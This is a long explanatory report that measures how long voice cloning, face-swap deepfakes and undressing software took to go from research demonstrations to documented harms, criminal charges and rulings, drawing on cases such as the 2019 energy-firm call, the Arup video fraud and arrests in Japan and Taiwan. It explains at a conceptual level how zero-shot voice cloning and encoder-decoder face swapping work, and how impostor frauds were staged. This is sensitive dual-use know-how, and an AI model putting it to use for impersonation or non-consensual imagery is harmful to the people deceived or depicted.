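# How Long AI Capabilities Take to Appear in Courts and Incident Records

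## The dates that define a lag

A new AI capability usually becomes public in a research paper or product demonstration. Harm comes later, if at all, and lawsuits and laws usually come later still. Voice cloning, deepfakes and automated fraud have now gone through most of that sequence. Voice cloning uses a recording of a person to generate speech in their voice. A deepfake is AI-generated or AI-altered video, image or audio that shows a real person doing or saying something they didn't. In automated fraud, software does work that a fraudster used to do, such as writing the messages or getting past an identity check. How long did each step take for these capabilities, and would the next one take about as long?

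If the interval between a demonstration and the first harm is fairly stable from one technology to the next, forecasters can use a demonstration this year to roughly date the first harm, and a bank or a legislature can tell how much time it has to prepare. The intervals also help in interpreting an absence of reported harm. Suppose researchers showed a capability eighteen months ago and nobody has reported any harm from it. That is decent evidence that something is holding the harm back if comparable capabilities took six months to produce a recorded harm, but very weak evidence if they took four years.

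### Six dates and the sum between them

People who quote lags often measure them between different pairs of dates without saying so. Six dates cover most of the choices. The months in the right-hand column are invented.

| Date | What happens on that day | Invented example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Demonstration date | Someone first shows in public that the capability works, in a paper or a demo | month 0 |
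| Tool date | People without specialist skill can first use it | month 24 |
| Harm date | The earliest documented harm done with it takes place | month 48 |
| Report date | That harm first becomes public | month 54 |
| Court date | A prosecutor brings the first charge, or a plaintiff files the first civil complaint, over such a harm | month 72 |
| Rule date | The first law or regulation written for the capability takes effect | month 90 |

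The court date marks an allegation. Judgments can come years afterwards and need dates of their own.

A lag is the time between any two of these dates, and it means nothing until both have names. A long lag is also a sum of shorter ones:

court − demonstration = (tool − demonstration) + (harm − tool) + (report − harm) + (court − report)

With the invented numbers, that is 72 = 24 + 24 + 6 + 18 months. Different people control each term. Engineers and companies decide the first, which is how long a laboratory result takes to become something an amateur can run. Offenders decide the second, which is how long they take to start using it. The third, the reporting delay, depends on victims and whoever they tell, and victims may be embarrassed or may not know what happened to them. The fourth depends on police, lawyers and how hard it is to find a defendant.

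The total lag alone is therefore a poor basis for a forecast. One technology might spend five years in laboratories and then reach a courtroom within a year. Another might spread within weeks, but prosecutors might take more than five years to identify a suspect. Both lags total about six years. If companies now turn research into products faster than they used to, the first total will shrink a great deal but the second will barely change.

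The choice of starting point matters just as much. In the invented example, the first harm came 48 months after the demonstration and 24 months after the tool, so criminals can be said to have taken either four years or two to pick up the technique. The size of the difference depends on when the tool appeared. If it had appeared in month 42, the lag would be four years from the demonstration but six months from the tool. In the original example, counting from the tool halves the lag to the first harm but shortens the lag to the court date by only a third, from 72 months to 48, because that lag also includes the 24 months between the first harm and the court date.

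The lag can be counted from either date. Counting from the demonstration suits people who follow research papers, while counting from the tool suits those who follow product launches. The tool date is less precise because "without specialist skill" is a matter of judgment. Code that a hobbyist can run after a weekend of effort may come out a year or two before a website with an upload button, so the tool date sometimes has to be given as a range.

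The six dates need not fall in the order of the table. A skilled offender can do harm before any easy tool exists, which makes the second term negative. Harm can even come before the demonstration. Perset and Aranda (2024) point out in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, a paper for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), that developing a system can do harm before anyone deploys it widely, for example if a model is trained on proprietary information in breach of copyright. The court date can also fall out of order, because the first charge or lawsuit need not concern the earliest harm. If the earliest victim stays silent for years, a later victim may sue before anyone hears of the first case. Sometimes the complaint is the first public account, so the report date and the court date are the same.

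The rule date depends least on the other dates, since legislators can act on a demonstration, a scandal or worry alone. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes two US state laws, California's and, from 2027, New York's, that require a handful of frontier AI developers to report catastrophic-scale harms, security breaches and loss-of-control events. The rule on catastrophic harms, at least, seems to have come before any such harm occurred. If so, the lag from harm to rule can't be computed until one happens, and it would then be negative.

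### Why working once is not enough

On the demonstration date, a method has worked at least once, often in the hands of the people who built it. Harm follows only if someone chooses that method over what they were doing before. *The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) divides the path from demonstration to harmful use into three stages. At the plausibility stage, researchers ask whether an AI system can carry out a particular malicious use at all. At the performance stage, they ask how well it does so, and at the observed use stage, they look for people doing it in the real world. Goldstein and Sastry had general-purpose systems such as chatbots in mind, but the stages fit a voice-cloning program well enough.

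Testers usually settle plausibility by red-teaming, which means attacking a system as a hostile user would. A positive result is fairly solid evidence that a capability exists, but a negative result is weak evidence that it doesn't, because a better prompt, an added tool or a second attempt may bring out an ability the testers missed. Goldstein and Sastry call this the capability elicitation problem. A capability may therefore exist for some time before anyone demonstrates it, so the demonstration date is the latest date on which it could have begun.

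Most of the interesting uncertainty is about performance, which covers how reliable the method is, what it costs, how easy it is to use and, above all, whether it beats the alternatives. Goldstein and Sastry illustrate the last point with a 2023 exercise in which MIT students got a chatbot to suggest four potential pandemic pathogens and explain how to make them. The exercise drew attention from policymakers and the press, but it did not compare the chatbot with an ordinary search engine, so it could not show that the chatbot gave the students any extra help. Follow-up studies that did test for extra help found less clear-cut results.

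The field experiment by Kreps and Kriner, which Goldstein and Sastry also describe, is an example of a stronger performance test. The experimenters sent letters to 7,132 American state legislators, some written by people and some by a language model, and counted the replies. Legislators answered the model's letters only a few percent less often than the human ones. Because the experiment compared the model's letters with human-written ones on real targets, it gives some idea of whether a person who wanted to fake public opinion would bother to switch to a model.

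The same reasoning applies to phone scams. A caller who pretends to be a grandson in trouble can already cry, blame the bad line, and ask for money before the victim can think, all at almost no cost. Cloned speech has to increase his takings enough to justify finding a recording of the grandson and learning the software. If it increases them only slightly, criminals may see no reason to use it for years after the demonstration. If the software becomes free and needs only a short clip, it can become worth using within months, with no advance in the underlying science. This is probably the best argument for keeping the tool date separate from the demonstration date, since price and ease of use are part of performance and tend to change when a product comes out.

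Observed use provides evidence that laboratory tests cannot. Goldstein and Sastry suggest looking at who uses a system, what they use it for and how often, any of which can surprise people who reasoned only from what the system can do. They recall that in the 1980s, US government analysts feared public encryption code would help the Soviets break into American networks, but the threat that emerged was criminals using encryption to hide their activities. Frequency matters because a single case is weak evidence that a use is common. A 2019 telephone fraud on a British energy firm, reportedly carried out with a cloned voice, can establish a harm date, but it doesn't show whether anyone else was doing the same.

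Malicious users hide, so many cases go undetected, and these may differ systematically from the ones that are found. A harm date is therefore the date of the earliest case found, and a better search can only move it earlier. A period without known cases after one release is also weak evidence about the next, because people who ignored an early version of a tool may adopt a later one.

### What an incident record counts

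Most evidence of observed use comes from public collections of reported AI harms. Three of these collections appear often in research, and they define an incident differently.

The AI Incident Database is modeled on aviation safety databases. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) describes how its editors review reports, mainly from news and trade media, and group those about the same event under one incident. By March 2026 the database held 1,366 incidents and 5,499 reports, according to figures from an MIT tracker cited in *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026). Its current rules, the *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026), define an incident as an alleged event that harms, or nearly harms, people, property or the environment, and in which an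 AI system played an important part. The working test is whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI. The editors do not rule on whether each allegation is true.

The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes an automated process in which a news service groups over 150,000 articles a day into events, and language models sort the AI-related events into incidents, hazards and irrelevant matter. The page gives two figures, about ten and about thirty, for how many of roughly 1,000 such events a day are kept as incidents or hazards. In the definition Perset and Aranda set out, an incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to actual harm. The harm can be to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment, and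 financial loss counts as harm to property. A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to such harm.

AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) is an independent repository. It began in June 2019 as a private project on the reputational risks of AI, according to the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, and later opened to the public. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) quotes its definition of an incident as a sudden event "that becomes public" and takes the form of a disruption, loss, emergency or crisis. On a literal reading, a harm is not an incident until it becomes public.

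The differences are clearest for near misses. Suppose a cloned voice has persuaded a victim to transfer money, and a bank employee steps in before the payment goes through. Atherton and McGregor use almost exactly this case as an example of near harm, so it counts as an incident in the AI Incident Database. The OECD's definitions group near misses with hazards instead. AIAAIC's wording leaves it unclear whether a bad scare counts as a disruption. According to the AI Incident Database's discussion of its criteria, aviation uses another distinction, in which a cockpit fire that the crew quickly puts out is an "incident", but becomes an "accident" if they are burned in the process. Because an "incident" may not have caused harm, anyone who wants a harm date has to check that the harm took place.

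The AI Incident Database treats laboratory results differently from near misses. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) discusses a report that slight changes to street signs could fool machine-learning systems, and does not count it as an incident because nobody had yet exploited the weakness. The database classes such cases as issues, a separate category for harm that has yet to occur or that nobody has detected. A search of its incidents will therefore rarely turn up the date a capability was demonstrated, which has to come from papers and product announcements.

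Counts of completed harms and lawsuits are lagging indicators because they change after what a forecaster wants to predict. A fall in the price of a cloning tool, or a series of near misses, might be a leading indicator, which changes beforehand.

The databases record only part of the harm that occurs, and the date on an entry is not always the date of the harm. Editors of the AI Incident Database prefer the day of the harmful event, or of the first harm in a continuing episode. When they can't establish either, Atherton and McGregor let them use, in order of preference, the date of a lawsuit or investigation, the date of the first public report, or the publication date of the source they started from. A later lawsuit over an event already on file is added to the existing entry and does not change its date. If the editors used the date of a lawsuit, the lag from harm to court computed from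 the entry is zero, and correcting it requires finding the date of the harm in the attached reports.

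## Voice cloning

Most accounts of criminal voice cloning begin in March 2019, when a caller who sounded like a German chief executive persuaded a British energy firm to transfer €220,000. In November 2016, Adobe had demonstrated software that could imitate a particular person's voice. The earliest criminal charges found over a cloned voice date from the spring of 2024. By those dates, the first harm came a little over two years after the demonstration, and the first charge more than seven years after it. Both intervals are uncertain, partly because nobody recorded the 2019 call.

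### How cloning works

In 2018, adding a new voice to a text-to-speech system usually required tens of minutes of the speaker's recorded speech, transcripts, and another round of training. The system in *Transfer Learning from Speaker Verification to Multispeaker Text-To-Speech Synthesis* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) needed only a few seconds of speech. The Google team built it from three separately trained neural networks.

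The speaker encoder turns a recording into a vector, here a list of 256 numbers, that captures how someone sounds regardless of what they are saying. The team trained it on a neighboring problem, speaker verification, in which the task is to decide whether two clips come from the same person. The training data held 36 million short utterances by about 18,000 English speakers in the United States. During training, the vectors for two clips of one speaker move closer together and those for different speakers move apart. The encoder scales every vector to length 1, so the closeness of two voices a and b is just the sum of the products of their entries:

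similarity(a, b) = a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + a₂₅₆b₂₅₆

The sum is 1 when the vectors point the same way and near 0 when they are nearly perpendicular. This doesn't require transcripts, and the recordings can be noisy, so suitable data is easy to collect.

The software first converts the text into phonemes (the distinct sounds of a language). The synthesizer then uses the phonemes and the vector to produce a spectrogram, a chart of how much energy the speech has in each of 80 frequency bands, with a new column every 12.5 milliseconds. The synthesizer receives the vector again at every step, so the same sentence with a different vector is spoken in a different voice.

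The vocoder, a network called WaveNet, then converts the spectrogram into an audio waveform one sample at a time, which gives good sound quality but takes a lot of computing.

Once the three networks exist, they can clone another person's voice without further training. The user supplies a clip of that person's speech and types a sentence. *Voice Cloning* (Azzuni and El Saddik, 2025) calls this zero-shot cloning, and defines few-shot cloning as retraining some or all of the model on a few seconds to five minutes of the target's speech.

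The 2018 clones sounded natural but did not closely resemble their targets. For one set of mostly British speakers who were not in the training data, raters using a scale of 1 to 5 gave the clones 4.20 for naturalness, against 4.49 for real recordings. For similarity, they gave 4.67 to two real recordings of the same person, 2.25 to recordings of two different people of the same gender, and 3.28 to a clone paired with its target, slightly below the midpoint of the other two scores.

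Software could also distinguish the cloned voices from the real ones. The team tested a separate verification system on ten real voices and ten clones of them, and its error rate was 2.86 percent at the setting where false matches and false rejections were equally common. Jia and colleagues checked this because they foresaw people using the method to impersonate others without consent. They concluded that a clone resembled its target, but not closely enough for anyone to confuse the two. The cloning system also failed to reproduce accents, which is relevant to what happened the following March.

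### From twenty minutes of audio to five seconds

Adobe's Project VoCo needed about 20 minutes of a person's speech to copy their voice. In April 2017, the Montreal company Lyrebird announced that it could do this with one minute of speech. According to The Next Web's *Eerie tech promises to copy anyone's voice* (2017), Lyrebird had posted convincing samples and was close to launching an online service. April 2017 is therefore another demonstration date, because the service had not yet launched.

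The Google team tried reference clips of different lengths. Similarity rose from 2.85 with one second of audio to 3.17 with two and 3.28 with five, then stopped improving. Two other groups had cloned voices from a few seconds of speech earlier in 2018, before the June paper. The audio needed fell from 20 minutes to five seconds in 19 months, a 240-fold drop, although the three systems probably differed in quality and nobody seems to have compared them directly.

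The drop in required audio from 20 minutes to a few seconds mattered more for private people than for executives. A chief executive leaves hours of speech in earnings calls, interviews and conference talks, so a requirement of 20 minutes was never much of an obstacle. For a private person whose voice appears in one short clip online, the drop made cloning possible. A forecaster predicting when frauds would appear could have counted from 2016 for frauds on companies, but 2018 is a better start for calls from someone impersonating a grandson.

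The date when an amateur could first clone a voice cheaply is harder to establish. By September 2019, Lyrebird let anyone build a "vocal avatar" from a minute of speech, and other systems were free on the web, according to the Daily Herald's *An AI first*, a reprint of a Washington Post report. The tool date therefore falls between April 2017 and September 2019.

Specialists gave different accounts of how easily a voice could be cloned. In the BBC's *Fake voices 'help cyber-crooks steal cash'*, from July 2019, the data scientist Alexander Adam said that training a convincing model cost thousands of pounds and typically took hours of good audio. Weeks later, Bobby Filar of the security company Endgame told reporters that nobody needed a doctorate in mathematics to use the services then on sale. Both may have been right, since Adam was describing a clone that would stand up to close listening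 and Filar was describing how easy it was to make any clone at all. A fraudster on a bad phone line needs a clone whose quality is somewhere between the two.

Lyrebird defended its decision to release the technology to everyone, arguing that the public would learn to distrust recordings. The Next Web's reporter was less sure and warned that employees might take orders over the phone from someone who only sounded like their boss.

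### The call to the energy firm

In March 2019, the head of a British energy company answered a call from a man he believed was his boss, the chief executive of the German parent company. The caller addressed him by name and asked him to send €220,000 (about $243,000) to a supplier in Hungary within the hour to avoid late-payment fines, and the payment details came by email. The director later wrote that he had thought the request "rather strange", but he recognized the voice and its slight German accent, and he paid.

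The thieves called again to say the parent company had reimbursed the money, and then a third time to ask for another payment. By then the refund had not arrived, and the call was coming from an Austrian number. The director phoned his real boss, and while they were talking the impostor called back and demanded to speak to the director. The director did not send the second payment, but the first had already moved from Hungary to Mexico and on to other accounts.

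The Wall Street Journal's *Fraudsters Used AI to Mimic CEO's Voice in Unusual Cybercrime Case* (2019) first reported the case. It had appeared by 30 August 2019, when Sjouwerman (2019) quoted from it in *AI Used For Social Engineering*, a post on a security company's blog. The reporting delay was therefore five to six months. The Washington Post followed a few days later with the director's emails. Both papers relied on the firm's insurer, Euler Hermes, which covered the loss and would not name the firm. ICAEW (2025), the English chartered accountants' institute, points out that the case became public only through the insurer.

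The claim that the voice was synthetic also rests on the insurer's account. There was no recording to analyze. Euler Hermes did not know which program the thieves had used, and the police investigation ended without a suspect. Rüdiger Kirsch, a fraud expert at the insurer, believed they had used commercial voice software. He tried one such product on his own voice and thought the copy sounded real. His test is decent evidence that the fraud was feasible in 2019, but it doesn't show that the thieves cloned the voice. A good human mimic could also have fooled a victim who expected to hear his boss.

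There are also technical reasons to doubt that the voice was cloned. The caller held a conversation with the victim, but someone using text-to-speech software has to prepare lines in advance or type while the victim waits. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was unclear whether the thieves had used bots to respond to the victim's questions. The accent is also hard to explain, because the best-documented system of the time could not reproduce accents, although a model retrained on hours of the executive's speech might have done so.

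An imperfect clone could still have worked. Saurabh Shintre, a researcher at the security company Symantec, told the Post that some faked voices would not fool a calm listener, but that thieves explained away the glitches by claiming to be in an elevator or a car, and used a deadline to stop the victim from thinking. The energy-firm caller set a one-hour deadline. A clone seems plausible, but no one outside the insurer has been able to check the alleged use of voice cloning in March 2019.

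The energy-firm case may not be the earliest use either. Symantec had already told the BBC about three companies whose financial officers sent money after calls from what seemed to be their chief executives. Axios' *The coming deepfakes threat to businesses* (2019) repeated the claim on 19 July and credited the BBC with the first report, so public reports of this kind of fraud began at least six weeks before the energy-firm story. Symantec gave no dates or company names, and would not tell the Post whether the energy firm was one of the three. The losses are also uncertain, because Axios reported that millions of dollars were stolen from each company, while the Post reported a loss in the millions in only one of the cases.

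The Next Web's *Fraudsters deepfake CEO's voice to trick manager into transferring $243,000* (2019) credited The Wall Street Journal with reporting the first ever case of AI voice fraud. The Journal had reported more cautiously that several officials had not heard of an earlier case, and that Philipp Amann of Europol, the European police agency, said others might have gone unreported or undetected.

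### The lag from each starting point

March 2019 is 28 months after the VoCo demonstration, 23 months after Lyrebird's announcement and nine months after the Google paper. For frauds against executives, the 28-month figure is probably the most useful, since a method that needed 20 minutes of audio was already enough for such targets. The nine-month figure is the least useful, because thieves with hours of a chief executive's speech don't need a method that works from five seconds, and the Google method would not have reproduced the accent.

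The lag from tool to harm is less certain. If Kirsch was right about commercial software, some product was good enough by March 2019, and the lag was between zero and 23 months. The exact day of the call matters little by comparison. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 200* dates it to 1 March, based only on the Journal's report. That day was a Friday, so the date is possible, but the Journal gave only the month, and March 2019 had five Fridays.

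Requiring stricter evidence changes the answer more. In June 2020 an employee of a technology company received a voicemail from someone who claimed to be the chief executive and wanted help with an urgent deal. The employee reported it instead of calling back, and the company gave the recording to NISOS, a security consultancy. Its analysts found unnaturally sharp peaks and valleys in the audio and no background noise at all. One thought somebody had chopped up the words and pasted them back together. Another said the voice sounded human but not enough like the chief executive. Vice published the clip in *Listen to This Deepfake Audio Impersonating a CEO in Brazen Fraud Attempt*.

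This is the earliest attempt found in which outsiders examined the audio, and it came 43 months after VoCo. Nobody lost money, so it is only a near harm. Criminals took 28 months to use the technique if the insurer's account is correct, but the earliest completed theft supported by a recording would date from some time after June 2020.

### From the first thefts to the first charge

The energy-firm fraud seems never to have reached court. Statisticians call such a case right-censored, meaning that the event being timed had not happened when observation ended. By December 2026, its lag from harm to court had exceeded 93 months, and because the investigation is closed, the case may never reach court. The court dates for voice cloning therefore come from other cases, only some of which involve theft.

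The US Department of Justice's *Application of the United States for an Order for a Commissioner's Appointment* (2021) describes a much larger theft on 15 January 2020, based on an account from authorities in the United Arab Emirates. A branch manager took a call from someone who sounded like the company's director and said the company was about to make an acquisition. Emails followed, apparently from the director and from a lawyer called Martin Zelner, who was supposedly coordinating the deal. When Zelner asked for $35 million, the manager sent it. Emirati investigators concluded that the thieves had simulated the director's voice with "deep voice" technology and that at least 17 people were involved.

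Justice Department lawyers filed the application on 13 October 2021, asking a court to help the Emirates obtain records of two accounts at an American bank. The accounts had received about $416,000 of the money. The lawyers did not charge anyone. They refer to "defendants" but describe the prosecutors in Dubai as still investigating, so it is unclear whether they had charged anyone by then.

The theft was publicly reported 21 months after it happened. It became public when a Forbes journalist found the court papers, according to Commsrisk's *Cloned Voice of Company Director Used for $35mn Bank Theft*. The theft might have stayed private for longer if a little over one percent of the money had not passed through the United States.

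Many reports describe the victim as a bank in the Emirates, which is probably a misreading of "branch manager". The application mentions only a "Victim Company". According to the Forbes article in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 147*, the manager worked for a Japanese company in Hong Kong.

In the earliest civil suit found, filed in New York on 6 May 2021, the voice actor Bev Standing alleged that TikTok was using her voice for its text-to-speech feature without permission or payment (*Complaint*, 2021). The Institute of Acoustics had hired her some years before, supposedly for translation work, and in November 2020 she discovered that TikTok had her recordings. Users could make the voice say anything, and some made it swear. She sued six months after her discovery, but the use must have begun before she learned of it.

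Standing's case counts as voice cloning only if the definition sets no limit on the amount of audio used. Some researchers reserve the term for systems that need little audio, and Standing had recorded about 10,000 sentences in 2018, according to a BBC report cited in Know Your Meme's *TikTok Settles Its Lawsuit With Original Text-to-speech Voice Actress*. She lost control of her voice either way, but her suit is poor evidence of how quickly courts see the results of cloning from a few seconds of audio.

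Standing's lawyer had no law written for synthetic voices to rely on, and pleaded violation of her right of publicity, false endorsement, unfair competition, deceptive practices and copyright infringement. The copyright argument twice refers to tattoos, apparently left over from an earlier case. No court ruled on these claims. Thalen, in *TikTok settles lawsuit with voice actress who says they used her voice*, reported a settlement the same year, and the two sides did not disclose the terms. Other voice actors sued the synthetic-voice company Lovo about three years after Standing's suit.

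The earliest criminal charge found in official records concerns calls made to voters before New Hampshire's presidential primary on 23 January 2024. Two days before the primary, thousands of voters received a call in a voice like President Biden's, which used one of his catchphrases and urged them to save their vote for November. The state's attorney general announced an investigation the next day. The New Hampshire Department of Justice's *Steven Kramer Charged with Voter Suppression Over AI-Generated President Biden Robocalls* (2024) records the indictment of Kramer, a political consultant, on 23 May for felony voter suppression and misdemeanor impersonation of a candidate. An arrest in Maryland in April 2024, over an allegedly faked recording of a school principal, may have come a few weeks earlier, which would shorten the lags to the first charge by a month.

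The months from each starting point are as follows.

| Event | From VoCo, November 2016 | From Lyrebird's announcement, April 2017 | From Jia and colleagues, June 2018 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Energy-firm call, March 2019 | 28 | 23 | 9 |
| Standing's complaint, May 2021 | 54 | 49 | 35 |
| Kramer's indictment, May 2024 | 90 | 85 | 71 |

Measuring from the 2018 paper instead of VoCo shortens the lag to the first alleged harm by two-thirds, but the lag to the first charge by only about a fifth. The New Hampshire calls became public within a day and led to an indictment within four months. Nobody is known to have been charged over a cloned voice in the rest of the 90 months between VoCo and the first charge, though at least one alleged theft using one had occurred by 2019.

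Kramer admitted orchestrating the calls, so the dispute was over whether they broke the law. A jury acquitted him on every count on 13 June 2025, almost 17 months after the calls, according to New Hampshire Public Radio's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025) and Ramer, in *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*. The federal telephone regulator had fined him $6 million in September 2024. In a separate lawsuit, the League of Women Voters reported, a court found that he had violated the Voting Rights Act, a federal telephone law and two state laws on political messages. It awarded damages to three voters and barred him from running such calls again. The case would therefore appear in a count of charges or civil judgments but not in a count of convictions.

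### Company frauds since 2024

In early 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British design and engineering firm, joined a video call with deepfakes of the chief financial officer and several colleagues. Fortune (2024) reported in May, when Arup's name became public, that the employee had been suspicious at first but then made 15 transfers worth $25.6 million.

Irakli Beridze, who headed a United Nations center on AI and robotics, described almost the same fraud in the Journal's 2019 article. An unfamiliar phone number had exposed the thieves in the case the article reported, and Beridze asked readers to imagine a video call with the chief executive's voice and familiar expressions, which would leave the victim with no doubts. The Arup call came about four and a half years later. Adding video changes the method because a worried employee who asks for a video call to check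 a voice may now see another fake.

On 5 November 2026, federal prosecutors in New York unsealed an indictment over a far larger set of alleged frauds. The US Department of Justice's *Three Foreign Nationals Arrested And Charged With Scheme To Use Super Intelligence* (2026) names Jacob Soall, Sharon Hazan and Guy Sheetrit, and puts the losses at $129 million. The department uses the term "super intelligence", but prosecutors describe impersonation by voice and image.

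According to ABC News' *Trio used AI to impersonate corporate execs* (2026), the three allegedly called employees while posing as their chief executive and asked for help with a confidential transaction. They then allegedly referred the employees to lawyers at large international firms, whom they also impersonated, and had the employees wire money to accounts the group controlled. The alleged victims include hospital systems in Missouri and California, a Rhode Island bank and a Florida pet food company. The largest loss ABC lists is $11.6 million, from a British financial technology company. The six losses it itemizes add up to about $32 million, a quarter of the total.

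Apart from its scale, this scheme closely resembled the January 2020 theft, which also used a director's voice, a secret deal and a lawyer who vouched for it. If the allegations are true, the method thieves used to take $35 million from one company in 2020 was working on many companies four and a half years later. Of the company frauds described above, this appears to be the only one in which prosecutors have publicly named the people they accuse. No court has yet tested the evidence, and all three defendants are awaiting extradition.

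The alleged frauds ran from July 2024 to February 2026. Authorities arrested Soall in Spain on 17 June 2026, Hazan in Spain on 5 August and Sheetrit in the United Kingdom on 7 September. The charge probably predates the November announcement, since a sealed indictment stays secret until prosecutors have it opened, often after an arrest. The first arrest came about 23 months after the earliest alleged fraud and about four months after the last. The public charges came about 28 months after the earliest and about nine months after the last.

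## Synthetic images and video

Pornography accounted for 96 percent of deepfakes online in 2019 and 98 percent in 2023, according to Baldocchi's law review article *Defective by Design*. The earliest harms and arrests found for synthetic pictures also involve sexual images, so most of the dates in this section are for such images.

Synthetic images and video came in two waves, and in both, abuse began almost as soon as the software was available. In November 2017, Reddit users began posting pornographic videos that showed actresses' faces on other women's bodies. In August 2022, Stability AI let anyone download a model that generates images from typed descriptions. By comparison, the first reported theft using voice cloning took more than two years to appear.

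### One encoder, two decoders

The program behind the Reddit videos was built from autoencoders, which are pairs of neural networks. The first network, the encoder, reduces a cropped photo of a face to a short list of numbers, and the second, the decoder, redraws the face approximately from that list. The list is too short to hold every pixel, so the encoder learns to keep the information most useful for redrawing the face.

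Swapping takes one encoder, E, and two decoders, as Mirsky and Lee (2020), in *The Creation and Detection of Deepfakes*, explain. Say that A is the actress and B is the performer in an existing video. The software trains on photos of both until each decoder can rebuild its own person:

D_A(E(a)) ≈ a, for every photo a of A

D_B(E(b)) ≈ b, for every photo b of B

Both sets of photos pass through the same encoder, so the list comes to describe things any face can have, such as an expression or a head angle. The features that make A look like A end up in A's decoder, which has never drawn anyone else. To make the swap, the software sends a frame of B to the wrong decoder:

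fake = D_A(E(b))

The output is A's face with B's expression and, as *MesoNet* (2018) notes, B's lighting. The software repeats this for every frame and blends each new face into the video.

According to Mirsky and Lee, programs of this kind needed about 2,000 to 5,000 portraits of each person. Two minutes of ordinary video contain about 3,600 frames, so actresses were easy targets. A private person was harder to copy unless the offender had videos of her. But an algorithm from a 2019 paper could animate a person from a single photo, and by late summer 2020 people were making memes with it, according to MIT Technology Review's *The year deepfakes went mainstream* (2020).

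Histories of deepfakes often begin with the June 2014 paper that introduced generative adversarial networks, or GANs. A GAN trains two networks against each other, one to make fake pictures and the other to tell them from real ones, until the fakes are hard to spot. The first harm came 41 months after that paper.

But the Reddit program didn't use a GAN. Its autoencoders learned only by rebuilding faces, and later programs such as DeepFaceLab added adversarial training as an option. *Fast Face-swap Using Convolutional Neural Networks*, which appeared in November 2016, is a closer precursor, and counting from there shortens the lag to 12 months. Mirsky and Lee date the first automated face swaps, which used older methods, to between 2004 and 2008, which would make the lag about a decade. November 2016 is probably the best starting point, because by then researchers had shown that a neural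 network could swap faces.

### The first posts

A Reddit user who called himself "deepfakes" made fake pornographic videos on a home computer with open-source code. The forum for them opened on 2 November 2017, according to Anderson, of Stanford's electrical engineering department. Cole (2017) described the videos in *Use of accessible, open-source AI to create fake pornography raises concerns*, which the technology site Motherboard published on 11 December. The reporting delay was at least 39 days, counted from the forum's opening, because the first posts may be older.

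In mid-January 2018, people in these forums produced an easy-to-use program called FakeApp, according to VICE's *Deepfakes Were Created As a Way to Own Women’s Bodies* (2018). It was free, and its developer had designed it for people without computer science training, according to Sophos News (2018). Engadget (2018) reported that by the end of the month tens of thousands of people were using the app to make fake pornography, some of it targeting private individuals. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Fake-porn videos are being weaponized to harass and humiliate women* (2019) described the same thing a year later.

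The lag from tool to harm was about zero, because the first public use of the program was itself the harm. The user "deepfakes" used it to make and post videos of women who had not agreed to appear in them. If FakeApp was the first tool for amateurs, the harm came two months before the tool.

The contrast with voice cloning makes sense because a thief who clones a voice has to fool someone who knows it, while the early videos didn't have to fool anyone. Sophos noted that one actress's face failed to track properly. Visitors to the forum knew the videos were fake and accepted crude face swaps, which were still humiliating for the actress. Ueda (上田) argues in *ディープフェイクと刑事法*, a law review article on deepfakes and criminal law, that even an obvious fake violates the sexual privacy of the person whose face appears in it.

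In June 2019 an anonymous developer released DeepNude, which turned a single photo of a clothed woman into a fake nude without the user having to train a model. The developer withdrew it within days, after Motherboard reported on it and shortly before Virginia's 2019 law on such images took effect, but copies kept circulating. By 2020, people had used a bot on the messaging app Telegram to make similar images of about 100,000 women and girls. DeepNude relied on a generative adversarial network (GAN), a method introduced in June 2014. That month is a fair starting point for "undressing" software, which makes the lag from research to tool 60 months.

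### Arrests in Japan and Taiwan

The earliest arrests found were in Japan, where police arrested two men in early October 2020 over pornographic videos with celebrities' faces. OECD's *Japanese Police Arrest Three for Deepfake Porn Targeting Female Celebrities* (2020) records three more arrests in November. According to the South China Morning Post, the three allegedly sold access to the footage through a website, and the charge was defamation.

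The Tokyo District Court ruled in deepfake defamation cases on 18 December 2020 and 2 September 2021. Ueda cites both rulings, and the first is the earliest conviction found. The 2021 ruling treated a deepfake as a claim that the victim had appeared in an adult film. The court had used similar reasoning in 2006, before deepfakes existed, when it held that photo collages with pop idols' faces on other people's bodies were defamatory because they asserted that the idols had really posed that way.

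Police priorities are therefore a likelier reason than a missing law for the 35-month delay between the Reddit forum's opening and the first arrests. An analyst quoted by the South China Morning Post thought officers were responding to calls to take sex-related cybercrime more seriously. The old law did have gaps. Ueda points out that an obvious fake might not count as defamation, since nobody would take it as a statement of fact. Japan's law against revenge pornography didn't apply because it covers only photographed bodies, and the body in a face swap belongs to someone else.

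In Taiwan's best-known deepfake case, the YouTuber Chu Yu-chen and his assistant used DeepFaceLab to put the faces of 119 politicians, influencers and other public figures into pornography, and sold access to the videos. The Taiwan High Court's appeal judgment, *臺灣高等法院刑事判決 111年度上訴字第3787號*, gives unusually exact dates, with an upload or production date for each victim. The earliest video dates from 7 January 2020 and the first public uploads from 20 July 2020. The police search took place on 17 October 2021, 15 months after the first public upload and 21 months after the first video.

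Such dates can be wrong even in court documents. The judges corrected several in the indictment, including the date of one video, which prosecutors had put at August 2020 but Chu had made in January.

In July 2022 the trial court sentenced Chu to five and a half years, but allowed him to pay a fine of NT$1,000 a day instead. The fine would total about NT$2 million, or 15 percent of the NT$13.4 million the two men had earned. Prosecutors appealed, and on 28 December 2023 the High Court sentenced him to five years with no option of a fine, plus 20 months that he could replace with one (Taipei Times, *Porn deepfaker sentenced*, 2023). The final sentence came 41 months after the first public upload.

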